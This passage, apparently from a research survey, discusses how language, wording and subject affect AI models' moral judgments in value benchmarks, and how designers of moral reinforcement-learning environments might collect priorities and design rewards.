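A survey may also be a poor guide to conduct. Yao and colleagues used participants' general questionnaires to predict which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, partly because priorities change with the subject. On average, participants ranked conformity above independence on questions about law and social justice, but well below it on personal life choices. The researchers used a language model to match participants' own words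 to the questionnaire's categories, which may have introduced errors, but 53% is still far too low for a designer to set an agent's priorities from a general survey.

### Answers that change with the language

A model's score can't be stable if its answers depend on wording, even when the population is well chosen. Johnson found that PaLM answered differently when asked how important religion is, how unimportant it is, or how "unimportant or important" it is. Averaging the answers across several wordings gives a steadier result, but the designers still have to choose the wordings.

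Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, studied a larger change of this kind. In one of their stories, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it judged the story in English but supported them when it judged a Chinese translation. The change might have come from the language of the story or the language of the model's written reasoning. An ordinary test can't separate the two because both change together.

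Li and colleagues tested nine models with the story and the reasoning each in English or Chinese. They used 847 stories from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted the rate at which models blamed the storyteller by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. The researchers note that they controlled only the reasoning a model writes down, and that their results apply only to these two languages. A benchmark should still report the language of both the story and the reasoning, because a hospital that tests a chatbot in English and then has it reason in Chinese may get different advice.

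The instructions can also change which language a model appears to handle better. In X-Value, GPT-5.2 was 83% accurate in Spanish and 57% in Chinese when given the short definition, but 68% accurate in Spanish and 79% in Chinese when given the full rules.

Li and colleagues also found that a broad label can make a difference in subject look like a difference in values. They had scored each story for "authority", but the Reddit stories were mostly about families and the Chinese stories mostly about institutions. Splitting the category into duty to family and duty to society improved their predictions of the models' verdicts. Without this split, designers who compared the two collections might have concluded that American and Chinese readers respect authority differently, when they had asked one group about parents and the other about employers.

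### What a reinforcement learning environment could borrow

Designers of a game like MoralityGym could collect priorities as Re3Culture does, by asking residents of a community to choose realistic situations and rank the norms that apply in each. They could then use these rankings as the game's morality chains. Since priorities change with the subject, a household robot might need one chain for sharing water and another for protecting privacy. The order seems to matter. When Yao and colleagues swapped the two values that a participant had ranked highest, the share of responses that a language model judged consistent with the ranking fell from 95.3% to 84.5%. But most responses were consistent with either order, so designers would also have to ask about cases where the order changes what the robot should do.

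A game could compare moral theories more cleanly than MoReBench-Theory does. Researchers could record an agent's episodes once and score the same recordings by both a Benthamite and a Scanlonian rule, so that differences in difficulty between scenarios would not affect the comparison. The checklists would not transfer, because they reward reasons and a robot that pulls a lever on a grid doesn't give any. Kant's theory depends heavily on the principle behind an act, so two robots that pull the same lever might deserve different Kantian scores even though their recordings would look identical.

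X-Value's rule for open questions wouldn't transfer either. A chatbot can describe two views about whether to flood a field to save a village, but a robot at the floodgate has to open it or leave it shut. The designers could accept both actions, or give credit for asking the people affected if there is time. They could also reward the most reversible action, as Ghasemi and Crowley suggest in their discussion of *Wu-Wei*.

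In Pancasila-Dilemmas, Supryadi and colleagues suggest scoring actions by the share of people who support them, which they note gives partial credit for minority choices. As a training reward, however, this score would produce majority rule. In the example with three votes for A and one each for B and C, an agent that always chooses A earns an average of 0.6. An agent that chooses A, B and C as often as the respondents did earns only 0.44, so training would eliminate the minority choices. If the same two villagers lose every vote about the well, the agent will ignore them every day, and the score for a single decision won't reflect that. To protect them, the designers would have to count how often each villager loses over a whole episode.

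Many developers train language models by asking people which of two responses they prefer, and the same method can train an agent from pairs of recorded episodes. But these preferences don't reliably reveal people's values. Yao and colleagues examined how people explained their choices in an existing set of conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Someone comparing two robots might prefer the one that moves more smoothly, even if it takes an unfair share of the water, so designers should ask specifically about the moral difference.

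Translating a question can't change the behaviour of an agent that doesn't use language, but it can change how people judge that behaviour. Li and colleagues cite psychological research showing that bilingual people sometimes make different moral judgments in a foreign language, often more utilitarian ones. Designers who hire Indonesian annotators to read English descriptions of an agent's behaviour may therefore get different labels than they would with Indonesian descriptions. Showing the annotators a recording of the behaviour would reduce this effect, but the designers would still have to choose a language for the question.
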